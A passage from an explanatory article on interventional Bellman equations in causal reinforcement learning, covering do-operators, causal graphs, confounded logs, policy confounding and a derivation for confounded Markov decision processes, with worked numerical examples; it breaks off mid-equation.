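# Interventional Bellman equations in causal reinforcement learning

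## What are a Bellman equation, a do-operator and a causal graph?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that make a series of decisions and collect rewards along the way. Most of its methods are based on a Bellman equation, a recursion that relates the long-run value of an action to its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to. An interventional Bellman equation is a variant for learners whose data come from somebody else's decisions. Its probabilities describe what happens when the agent itself sets the action. How often an outcome followed an action in the data can be a misleading estimate of these probabilities if whoever chose the actions was reacting to something the data leave out.

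The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the Bellman equation in the 1950s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the causal notation in the 1990s. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write that reinforcement learning and causal inference evolved with "virtually no interaction", so a newcomer needs some vocabulary from each.

### Values and the ordinary Bellman equation

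The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s'. In a medical problem, s might be the patient's condition and a the choice of drug. "Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend on the past only through the current state and action. T(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to s' after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the average reward.

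A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(a | s) the probability of taking a in state s. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) use the common name "effective horizon" for this bound because it is also roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9.

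Two functions measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, even if π would not select it, and follows π afterwards. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π selects in s.

The return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations of both sides gives the Bellman equation for evaluating a policy:

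Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) Σ_a' π(a' | s') Q^π(s', a')

There is one such equation for every pair of state and action, and all of them are linear, so anyone who knows T and r can solve the system directly. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over next actions:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a')

An optimal policy takes, in each state, the action with the largest Q*.

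A toy inventory problem from Bareinboim and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. It has two states, two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In either state, the better action gives an average reward of 0.82 a day and the worse one gives 0.18. Taking the better action every day has a value of 0.82/(1 − 0.9) = 8.2. Taking the worse action once and the better one every day after has a value of 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56. So in both states, Q* is 8.2 for the better action and 7.56 for the worse one.

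The maximum makes the second equation nonlinear, so it is usually solved by value iteration, which starts from any table of guesses, computes the right-hand side, takes the result as the new table, and repeats. This converges because the right-hand side is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, their maxima and the averages of those maxima also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces that bound to γd. Q* is therefore the only solution, and after k passes the largest error is at most γ^k times its initial value. At γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut the error at least a hundredfold, and as Chen and colleagues stress, the number of passes does not depend on the size of the state and action spaces.

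The contraction argument works for any table of probabilities T, so if T is wrong, the iteration still converges just as fast, but to the wrong values.

### Where the numbers come from

An agent rarely knows T and r in advance, so it has to estimate them, or estimate Q* directly, from experience. In online learning, the agent gains this experience by acting in the environment, and it has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against exploiting the ones that already look good. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of records. One or more behaviour policies, human or machine and possibly unknown, chose the actions in those records. The target policy is the policy the learner wants to evaluate or improve. Much of the literature uses "off-policy" for any learning about a target policy from the actions of a different behaviour policy.

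Chen and colleagues name two difficulties of offline learning: the records may cover too few of the relevant situations, and the behaviour policy may visit different situations than the target policy would. Both concern how much data there is and which situations it covers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a different problem. They distinguish acting ("do") from observing ("see") and point out that a learner who only observes may lack information that the person acting had. For example, a physician may base a prescription on something about the patient that is never recorded in the file. Collecting more such files would not solve this problem, and explaining why requires a model of how the actions were chosen.

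### Structural causal models and do(a)

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) sets out the structural causal model, which most of this work uses. The model has background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Each variable inside the model has a function that computes it from background variables and some of the other variables inside the model. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

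Bareinboim and colleagues give a clinic as an example. Let u be a patient's age, rescaled so that it runs evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians choose between treatments 0 and 1, and r is 1 if the patient recovers. With one free coefficient set to 0.2, the two mechanisms are:

a ← 1 if u < 0.8, otherwise 0

r ← 1 if u < 0.4 − 0.2a, otherwise 0

So the oldest fifth get treatment 0 and everyone else gets treatment 1. The arrows stand for assignment, so the equations can't be rearranged like algebraic ones. Moving age to the left, for example, would make recovery determine age.

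Running the model unchanged produces the observational distribution, which is what a log of the clinic would contain. No patients on treatment 0 recover, because they all have u of at least 0.8. Patients on treatment 1 all have u below 0.8, and the quarter of them with u below 0.2 recover.

The operator do(a) replaces the function that chose the action in the model with the constant a, and keeps all the other functions and the background distribution. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, calls this a "minimally invasive intervention". The altered model produces the interventional distribution. In the clinic, 40 per cent of patients recover under do(a = 0), which gives everybody treatment 0, and only 20 per cent recover under do(a = 1). Treatment 0 is therefore better, although it looked useless in the log because it had gone only to patients whom neither treatment would have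 cured.

The operation makes sense only if the mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that replacing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption would fail in the clinic if patients took their pills less regularly once a machine prescribed them. Critics of do(x) have also asked what it could mean for variables nobody can set directly, such as race or cholesterol level, and Pearl replied to them in a 2019 paper. That objection is better known but matters less here, because an agent can set its own actions, almost by definition.

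An agent usually observes the state before choosing an action. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore replace the mechanism that originally determined the action with a policy π. The agent observes s, draws a from π(a | s), and performs do(a). Each step of online learning is an intervention in this sense, so an online learner can estimate the effects of its actions by counting outcomes. Pearl adds that trial and error covers only the actions tried, and that predicting the effect of an untried action requires a causal model.

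### Causal graphs and the factorisation

A learner almost never knows the functions, but it may know or assume which variables each function takes as inputs. A causal graph records this. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to it from every input of its function. For the clinic, with age drawn as the node u, the graph is a triangle: u → a, u → r and a → r. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the action and of what follows. When a common cause is hidden, many authors leave out its node and join the two variables it affects with a dashed double-headed arrow.

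The graph contains far less information than the model. Changing −0.2a to +0.2a in the recovery rule makes treatment 1 the better choice, but the triangle stays the same. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another. The graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows, each of which rules out an influence.

Even so, the graph fixes how the joint distribution splits into factors, provided that it has no cycles and that the background inputs of different variables are independent. There is one factor per variable, conditional on the variables with arrows into it. For the triangle, Pearl (2014) gives the two versions, which in the present notation are

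P(u, a, r) = P(u) P(a | u) P(r | a, u) before the intervention, and

P(u, r | do(a)) = P(u) P(r | a, u) after it.

The factor P(a | u), which describes how the physicians chose based on age, is gone, and the other two are unchanged. If an agent draws its action from a policy, the policy's probabilities replace the missing factor. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists three names for this rule: the g-formula, the manipulated density and the truncated factorisation.

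Summing over u gives the effect of the action on the reward. It helps to put it next to the ordinary conditional probability:

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_u P(u) P(r | a, u)

P(r | a) = Σ_u P(u | a) P(r | a, u)

The two averages differ only in their weights. The first is taken over the ages of all patients, and the second over the ages of patients who received treatment a. For treatment 0 in the clinic, the second puts all its weight on the oldest fifth of patients.

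### Open and blocked paths

One can often see from the graph alone where an association comes from. A path is any route along the arrows, with or against their direction, that visits no node twice. To condition on a variable is to look only at cases in which it has the same value. Whether a path is open depends on what one conditions on and on the shape of the path at each node in between. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) has a compact statement of the rules, and the triangle happens to contain every shape they cover:

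- A fork, a ← u → r, is open until one conditions on u.
- A chain, u → a → r, is open until one conditions on a.
- A collider, a → r ← u, is blocked until one conditions on r or on something that r influences.

A path is blocked if at least one node on it is blocked. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent in any distribution compatible with the graph. If some path is open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution, but not necessarily in all of them.

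In the clinic's log, treatment and recovery are associated through two open paths. One is the arrow a → r, which is the effect to be estimated, and the other is the fork through age, a ← u → r. Comparing patients of the same age blocks the fork. An intervention removes it by erasing the arrow u → a, which works even if nobody recorded the patients' ages.

Unlike the other structures, a collider blocks a path by default, and conditioning on it opens the path. Suppose the clinic now chooses treatment by tossing a coin. Age and treatment are then unrelated among patients as a whole, because the only path left between them runs through r and is blocked there. Among patients who recovered, however, the two are related: those on treatment 1 all have u below 0.2, while those on treatment 0 have u up to 0.4. So conditioning on more variables is not always safer, and selecting records by outcome can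 create an association between two variables even when neither causes the other and they share no cause.

### Identification and notation

Identification is the problem of whether a causal quantity can be determined from a log. Pearl's 2009 survey defines a quantity as identifiable under given assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the recorded variables the same distribution also give the quantity the same value. In the clinic example, P(r | do(a)) is identifiable if the log includes age and patients of each age received each treatment, because every term in its sum over u is then a frequency in the log. This clinic does not meet the second condition, since patients of some ages did not receive every treatment.

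Without records of age, the treatment's effect is not identifiable, as a second clinic proves. Physicians there give treatment 1 to 80 per cent of patients, chosen by lottery. Treatment 0 cures nobody, and treatment 1 cures a random quarter of those who receive it. The triangle still fits, though age influences neither treatment nor recovery. This clinic's log of treatments and recoveries would match the first clinic's in every frequency, so more records of the same kind could not distinguish the two. Yet do(a = 0) cures nobody here, whereas it cured 40 per cent of patients in the first clinic.

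For sequential problems the following notation holds throughout. The letters s, a and r are the state, action and reward, and u is a hidden variable. The two kinds of transition probability are

T_obs(s' | s, a) = P(s' | s, a), the frequency with which s' followed in the log, and

T_do(s' | s, a) = P(s' | s, do(a)), the probability of s' if the agent sets the action.

The average rewards r_obs(s, a) and r_do(s, a) follow the same pattern. Many sources, including Pearl and Bareinboim and colleagues, write X for the action and Y for the reward, and Bareinboim and colleagues write T_exp for T_do. An interventional Bellman equation replaces the T and r of the ordinary equation with T_do and r_do. Both the observational pair and the interventional pair fit the usual definition of a Markov decision process, so a learner who estimates T from a log can run value iteration to convergence without any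 sign that they used T_obs instead of T_do.

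## When does acting lead to different transitions than the data show?

The clinic log, which omitted patients' ages, was misleading about a single decision. In a sequential problem, the Bellman equation repeats such an error at every step, so a moderate error in one transition probability can become a large error in value.

### A machine and its operator

A machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 forever once it breaks. The discount factor is 0.9. At each step, the machine receives a new piece of material, which is soft or hard with equal probability, independently of earlier steps. Running fast keeps the machine working with probability 0.9 on soft material and 0.3 on hard material. Running slowly keeps it working with probability 0.8 on either. Only the operator can see the material. The operator runs the machine fast with probability 0.9 when the material is soft and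 0.1 when it is hard. The log contains the speed and whether the machine still works, but not the material.

Because the operator saves high speed for soft material, 90 per cent of the fast steps in the log had soft material. The logged survival rate at high speed is therefore

T_obs(working | working, fast) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

An agent that cannot see the material and sets the speed to fast will get soft material only half the time:

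T_do(working | working, fast) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

At low speed the material makes no difference, so both probabilities are 0.80.

If a policy keeps the machine working with probability p at each step, the Bellman equation for a working machine is V = 1 + 0.9pV, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9p). This gives the following values:

| | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Survival per step in the log | 0.84 | 0.80 |
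| Survival per step if the agent sets the speed | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Value computed from the log | 4.10 | 3.57 |
| True value | 2.17 | 3.57 |

A learner who relies on the log will run the machine fast, expecting 4.10 but getting 2.17. Running it slowly would have brought 3.57. The optimality equation leads to the same mistake when it uses logged probabilities. For a working machine, it then gives a Q* of 4.10 for fast and 3.95 for slow, but the true values are 2.93 and 3.57.

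The survival rate is off by 0.24, but the value is off by almost a factor of two because survival probabilities multiply across steps. A machine running fast would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting ten steps at the logged rate, but its real chance is 0.6 per cent.

How large the gap is depends on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the choice and how much it matters for the outcome. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write out the observational and interventional averages for rewards. Subtracting one from the other, with transitions in place of rewards, gives

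T_obs(s' | s, a) − T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_u P(s' | s, a, u) [P(u | s, a) − P(u | s)].

For high speed this is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. For low speed the two terms cancel, although the operator's choice of low speed also depended on the material.

Confounding does not always reverse the ranking. Suppose the operator ran the machine fast with probability q on soft material and 1 − q on hard. The logged survival rate at high speed would be 0.3 + 0.6q, which exceeds 0.80 only if q is above 5/6. At q = 0.7, a learner using the log would still overestimate the value of always running fast, at 2.84 instead of 2.17, but would correctly choose the low speed.

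### Two machines with the same log

Now take an unconfounded machine, which survives with probability 0.84 at high speed and 0.80 at low speed on any material. Its operator tosses a coin to choose the speed. For both machines, the four possible entries for a working step have the same probabilities:

- 0.42 for fast and still working
- 0.08 for fast and broken
- 0.40 for slow and still working
- 0.10 for slow and broken

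While either machine works, its steps are independent of each other, so entire histories also have the same probabilities for both machines. As with the two clinics, a log of any length would not be enough to tell the machines apart.

Yet always running fast is the better policy on the unconfounded machine, where its value really is 4.10, and the worse policy on the confounded machine. A method that takes only the log as input must recommend the same policy for both machines, so it will be wrong about one of them. Choosing to run fast lowers the value by 1.40 on the confounded machine, and choosing to run slowly lowers it by 0.53 on the unconfounded one.

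It is possible to say exactly what the log lacks. In half of all steps on the confounded machine the operator chose high speed, and 84 per cent of those went well. In the other half the operator chose low speed, mostly because the material was hard. Had the operator run those steps fast, the survival rate would have been 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The interventional probability is the average over both halves:

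0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.60.

The 0.36 describes runs that never took place. It must lie between 0 and 1, so the value can be bounded. A record of the material would determine the 0.36.

### The general result

Bareinboim and colleagues consider the causal graph of a Markov decision process in which hidden variables may influence both an action and the reward or next state that follows. They prove that for any model with this graph, another model with the same graph has the same T_obs and r_obs but different T_do and r_do.

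The inventory problem illustrates this. An agent earns an average of 0.82 a day from the better action and 0.18 from the worse one. In the log of the store's human manager, however, profit averages 0.1 a day for every state and action, because a hidden operating error affects both the manager's order and the day's profit. A Bellman equation with these logged rewards assigns every policy a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so it gives no reason to prefer either action, although the best policy is worth 8.2. Even an agent that took the worse action every day would collect 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8, more than the manager does, because its orders would be unrelated to the error. But the logged profits would look the same in a store where profit came by chance on one day in ten, and in that store no policy could be worth more than 1.

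Testing whether the logged process is Markov would not reveal the problem, because the inventory and machine logs both pass that test.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the converse, that interventional data do not determine observational data. A store without any hidden common cause can respond to an agent's orders exactly as the original store does, with 0.82 and 0.18, but its log would show those same values, not 0.1. This matters when agents pool their experience. An agent whose own trials on the machine gave survival rates of 0.60 and 0.80 cannot work out from those rates how well the operator does. The operator's machine survives 82 per cent of steps, whereas the machine of an operator who ran it fast equally often but ignored the material would survive only 70 per cent.

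Logged data do not determine T_do, an instance of what Bareinboim and colleagues call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The theorem involves three ranked layers of questions, about seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. It states that for almost all causal models, data from a lower layer do not determine the answers to questions in a higher one. It does not imply that observed and interventional transitions differ greatly in any particular application. It also concerns what can be inferred from the data alone, whereas a learner often also knows who chose the actions and on what basis.

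### When the two transition probabilities agree

That knowledge is enough in two common situations: the agent chose the actions itself, or the recorded state contains every cause of the logged action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, cover both with one lemma. Let x be a set of recorded variables that includes all direct causes of the action a, and let y be any outcome. Then

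P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a).

The proof uses the factorisation of the joint distribution, in which do(a) changes only the probability of the action given its causes. The conditional probability on the right is the ratio P(y, x, a)/P(x, a). Since x fixes all the causes of the action, the action's factor has the same value in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Under do(a) the factor is 1, which leaves the same ratio. The cancellation requires the factor to be positive, so the proof needs the overlap condition that the behaviour policy sometimes took action a in situation x.

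On the machine, the operator's choice of speed depends only on the material and a random element. When the material is soft, the survival rate at high speed is 0.9 whether the operator chose that speed or an agent set it. Schulte and Poupart extend this equality from rewards and transitions to Q-values, which are defined recursively from both.

Bareinboim and colleagues state a similar condition, which they call "no unmeasured confounder". The recorded history must contain every cause of the action that lies inside the model, and the action's random input must be independent of the random inputs to all other variables. If overlap also holds, ordinary dynamic programming on the log gives correct values. In their simulated two-stage treatment, where the condition holds, the value computed from the log, 0.6757, matches the one computed from the mechanisms.

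Whether the condition holds depends on which variables the learner analyzes as well as which ones the log contains. In the same treatment example, Bareinboim and colleagues consider policies that ignore the patient's state. The physicians' choices depended on that state, so a learner who leaves it out of the analysis violates the condition even though the log records the state.

A hidden variable that influences only the action, or only the outcome, does not make the probabilities differ. The probabilities also agree for an action that the operator always takes in a given state, because the data then include that action's outcome for every step in that state.

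### Does online learning need a causal correction?

Schulte and Poupart conclude from their lemma that online learning is already causal. An agent that explores for itself bases its actions on what it observes and remembers, so it has access to all their causes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In online learning, the policy that collects the data and the policy the agent learns use the same observations.
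2. So the agent observes every cause of the logged actions.
3. By the lemma, conditional probabilities then equal interventional ones.

This covers agents that sometimes explore at random, and agents that learn from a buffer of their own past experience, because the older policies used the same observations. The variables conditioned on must include the agent's memory, because it also influences the actions.

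Schulte and Poupart's example is a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. From there, a healthy player scores if the goalkeeper is unfit, which is half the time, and an injured player never scores. The player knows their own health and correctly estimates a scoring chance of 1/2. A coach who doesn't know which players are injured also records 1/2 for close shots. But if the coach tells everyone near the goal to shoot, only 1/4 of the shots will go in, since half the players are injured. In Schulte and Poupart's slides for a talk, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, a coach copies a rival team's shooting in this way and then wrongly blames the players.

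The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues seems to contradict this. It describes the rewards and transition probabilities of ordinary reinforcement learning as "not causally estimated but rather statistically estimated", and these estimates come from the agent's own interaction with the environment.

Suppose an agent that cannot see the material runs the machine itself and tosses a coin to choose the speed. The material cannot influence the coin, so about half of the agent's fast steps will have soft material, and the survival rate it observes on fast steps will approach 0.60. The agent can estimate this rate by counting, without any causal correction. A hundred fast steps would give a standard error of about 0.05, enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.84, but they would also break about 40 machines, which is a good reason for wanting to use the operator's log instead.

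The survey's own formulas lead to the same conclusion. They imply that estimates are biased if P(u | s, a) differs from P(u | s), which cannot happen when the agent's choice has no connection to u beyond the state. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also note that their causal Bellman operator reduces to the classical one when there is no confounding. So their remark is right about the procedure, which uses no causal model, but a statistical procedure can still give a causal result. The analysis of a randomised drug trial is statistical too, and its result is causal because the drug was assigned at random.

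Confounding depends on who acted and on what the learner can observe. The machine is the same whether the operator or the agent runs it, but only the operator's log is confounded. Schulte and Poupart's account captures this better, and its disagreement with Da Costa Cunha and colleagues is about more than wording. They arrange environments in a hierarchy, in which a "causal MDP" is a kind of environment that has hidden confounders and requires causal inference.

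Their account has weak points, mostly in how they apply it. They list on-policy learning, in which the target policy is the one that produced the data, as sufficient for the equality. Suppose an engineer who cannot see the material evaluates the operator's policy from the operator's log. The overall survival rate of 0.82 gives a value of 3.82, which is correct. But the engineer may also want to know what would happen if the machine ran fast for one step and the operator then took over again. The value estimated from the log is 3.89, a slight improvement, but the true value is 3.06. So using the same policy is not sufficient if the evaluator sees less than the operator did.

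Schulte and Poupart (2025) avoid this in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* Their key question is whether the learning agent could itself execute the behaviour policy, which requires access to everything that policy used. The engineer could not execute the operator's policy, and the coach could not execute the players'.

Their other sufficient condition is complete observability. Their example is the collection of expert games from which the Go program AlphaGo first learned, since nothing on a Go board is hidden. However, a player's strength influences the move and is not visible on the board. Strong players also tend to meet strong opponents, who reply differently. The lemma is still correct, but applying it to these games is doubtful because a fully visible board does not guarantee that every cause of a move is recorded.

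Online agents can also lose the guarantee. If a human supervisor sometimes overrides the agent, and the agent's buffer stores the action actually carried out, then the supervisor's reasons affect the stored action, and the agent may not observe those reasons. The equality also doesn't cover questions asked in hindsight. Suppose a healthy hockey player passes and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been unfit, so the player would certainly have scored by shooting instead, although the chance of this was 1/2 before the goal. Schulte and Poupart show that conditional probabilities cannot answer such questions even online, but an ordinary Bellman equation contains no counterfactual terms.

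Briglia (2026) accepts Schulte and Poupart's result "under specific conditions" in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of doctoral research. He argues that standard methods often struggle outside those conditions, and names partial observability, off-policy data, distribution shift and the presence of other agents. These difficulties have different causes. Off-policy data from the agent's own buffer are not confounded, and a hidden variable that no logged action responded to lowers performance without biasing the estimates. If the environment changes or other agents adapt, T_do itself changes, and an estimate that was correct before is out of date. Briglia also reports that agents learned from fewer samples when they used a causal model to rule out unpromising actions, including in online learning. A causal model can therefore help an online learner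 even when there is no bias to correct.

### Policy confounding

An agent that chooses all its own actions can still misjudge their effects if its representation of the state leaves something out. The simplest case is ordinary confounding. Suppose the agent senses the material and chooses the speed as the operator did, but keeps value estimates only for "working" and "broken". It will compute a survival rate of 0.84 at high speed from its own experience. The lemma does not apply because the estimates don't condition on the material, which is a cause of the action.

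*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a less obvious case, called policy confounding, which arises from the agent's earlier actions. In the paper's main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It receives +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it. Once the agent has learned to take the upper route on one signal and the lower route on the other, it can tell from its location which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal and still make no mistakes, as long as it stays on its route.

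Their definition applies the do-operator to the state representation, not to the action. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent retains. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the corresponding transition probabilities differ. Here do(Φ(s)) means setting the retained variables to given values and considering every state that has those values, including states the policy never visits. In the maze, an agent following its usual policy always receives +1 at the green goal. If something else placed it there, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues also prove that whenever a policy allows the agent to get by with fewer variables than the task in general requires, the policy confounds the reduced representation.

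This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's lemma. When location is the only cause of the agent's moves, the estimates correctly predict the effect of a different move for an agent that arrived by its usual route. But the fraction of visits to a location in which the signal was green depends on the agent's earlier moves. The estimated transition probabilities therefore hold only for the policy that generated the data, whereas a Bellman equation for comparing policies needs probabilities that hold for all of them.

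Suau and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds with ten random seeds each. They trained agents in the original maze and evaluated them in a version with a patch of ice that moved them from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's recent data, at first improved in both versions, but their returns on the icy version fell as they settled on fixed routes. DQN, which learns from a buffer of older experience, performed optimally in both versions with a buffer of 100,000 steps, but its performance on ice also declined when the buffer held only 10,000. More varied experience prevented both declines, when random actions replaced 20 per cent of PPO's choices and when DQN with the small buffer kept exploring 10 per cent of the time.

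The effect can occur even when no variable is hidden. In another of the three grid worlds, the agent observes its full position at every step but learns to ignore its row, because its usual route never leaves the top one. It then fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also mention policy confounding, which is the best support for their view that an agent's own experience can mislead it. However, the remedy is to retain the ignored variable or vary the routes, not to adjust for a confounder of the current action. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, distinguishes policy confounding from confounding in imitation learning, where the agent plays no part in creating the misleading correlation.

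Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in larger systems, though they cite earlier reports of agents that used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far they had got in a task. Random noise does not reliably fix the problem. In the third grid world, where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door, noise did not remove the misleading correlation.

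## How does the Bellman equation follow from a causal graph, and what must be assumed?

Replacing T and r with T_do and r_do in the Bellman equation needs a proof. The equation holds only if the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, which is often not the case when a process has hidden variables. The machine meets this condition because each piece of material is independent of the last, and the same proof works for any process with the same independence.

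### The confounded Markov decision process

A confounded Markov decision process repeats three draws at every step, starting from a recorded state s:

1. A hidden variable u comes from a distribution P(u | s).
2. The behaviour policy chooses an action a with probability β(a | s, u).
3. The reward r and the next state s' come from a joint distribution P(r, s' | s, a, u).

There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1. The log contains s, a and r but not the hidden variable u. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a driver who brakes because the road is icy. If the car's sensors do not register ice, the ice is the hidden variable, and it affects both the braking and the chance of an accident.

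In the causal graph, the hidden variable u has arrows to a, r and s'. The missing arrows represent the assumptions. No arrow leads from one step's hidden variable to the next step's, or from a to u, and earlier variables affect the current step only through s. Every path from the past to the future therefore passes through s in a chain, and conditioning on s blocks it.

Definitions differ slightly. *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) restricts the reward to 0 or 1. *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, technical report, 2024) makes u noise that is independent of the state, whereas Wang and colleagues let its distribution depend on s. These two definitions of u are equivalent, because one can always write a draw from P(u | s) as a function of s and independent noise.

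### The derivation

The value of a target policy π in state s is the expected return of an agent that starts there and lets π choose every action:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | s₀ = s, do(π)]

The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention like do(π) soft, because the action still depends on other variables, and an intervention like do(a) hard.

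**Replacing the behaviour policy.** By the factorisation rule, the probability of a logged history, including its hidden variables, is P(s₀) times one group of factors per step:

P(u_t | s_t) β(a_t | s_t, u_t) P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, u_t)

Under do(π), the group for step t becomes

P(u_t | s_t) π(a_t | s_t) P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, u_t)

This replacement assumes that changing the policy leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so the outer two factors stay the same. It also assumes that the hidden variable is not an input to the target policy, so π depends on s_t alone.

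**Summing out the hidden variable.** The probability of a recorded history is the sum of these products over all possible sequences of hidden values. Here the derivation needs the hidden variable to be memoryless. Each u_t then appears only in the factors of its own step, and the sum over sequences splits into a separate sum for each step. Since π(a | s) does not contain u, it moves outside the sum:

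π(a | s) Σ_u P(u | s) P(r, s' | s, a, u)

The sum is P(r, s' | s, do(a)), because setting the action from outside leaves the distribution of u in state s as it was. The Bellman equation needs only two things from it, the distribution of the next state and the average reward:

T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) P(s' | s, a, u)

r_do(s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) E[r | s, a, u]

In the log, β depends on u and so has to stay inside the sum. The result, which Wang and colleagues set beside the interventional formula, is

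T_obs(s' | s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) β(a | s, u) P(s' | s, a, u) / Σ_u P(u | s) β(a | s, u)

If β does not depend on u, it cancels and T_obs equals T_do.

**Splitting off the first step.** The return splits in the same way as for the ordinary Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) { r_do(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_do(s' | s, a) E[r₁ + γ r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, s₁ = s', do(π)] }

Once u is gone, the factors for step 1 and later contain nothing older than s₁, so the conditions s₀ = s and a₀ = a make no difference. This is the Markov property, and it again relies on the hidden variable being memoryless. What remains is the expected return of an agent that starts from s' one step later. If the mechanisms are stationary, meaning the same at every step, the later start does not matter and this expectation is V^π(s'). The result is the interventional Bellman equation:

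V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r_do(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_do(s' | s, a) V^π(s') ]

For Q, the agent sets the first action by do(a) and follows π afterwards, so the outer average over actions disappears:

Q^π(s, a) = r_do(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_do(s' | s, a) Σ_a' π(a' | s') Q^π(s', a')

The equation for the best policy is

Q*(s, a) = r_do(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_do(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a')

For each s and a, T_do is an average of probability distributions, so it is also a probability distribution. Together with r_do it defines an ordinary Markov decision process, and the contraction argument applies unchanged. Each equation therefore has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it. By the standard theory, some policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as any other policy that does not take u as input, even one that uses the whole recorded history.

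Hidden variables usually make planning harder than this. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only part of the state and has to keep updating its beliefs about the rest. Wang and colleagues classify the confounded process as a simplified case in which summing out the hidden part still leaves a Markov decision process. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) instead call the two models complementary. Wang and colleagues' description is more exact for an agent that acts, because the unseen part of the situation, u, always has the distribution P(u | s), so the agent has no beliefs to update. Zhang and Bareinboim's description fits the log, since an agent can lack information about the state even when no hidden variable influenced the logged actions.

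### Solving the equation for a confounded clinic

The 2016 paper has an example small enough to solve by hand. At each visit, a physician measures whether a patient's corticosteroid level is low or high, decides whether to give a drug, and records whether the patient is healthy. The reward is 1 if the patient is healthy. The patient's mood and wealth also affect health. Each is good or bad with equal probability at every visit, and neither is recorded. The physician gives the drug if exactly one or all three of these conditions hold: the corticosteroid level is high, the patient's mood is bad, and the patient is poor.

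In Zhang and Bareinboim's table, the chance of being healthy for a patient with a low level who gets the drug is 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8, depending on mood and wealth. The interventional reward is the plain average of the four, 0.55. The physician gives the drug only in the two cases with 0.2 and 0.3, so the log shows 0.25. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Level | Drug | r_do | r_obs | Chance of a low level next time |
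|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Low | Yes | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| High | No | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| High | Yes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Mood and wealth do not affect the next level, so T_obs and T_do agree and only the rewards are confounded. The drug makes no difference to the average immediate reward. The best policy therefore aims for a low level next time, by withholding the drug when the level is low and giving it when it is high. With γ = 0.99, its values satisfy

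V(low) = 0.55 + 0.99 [0.9 V(low) + 0.1 V(high)]

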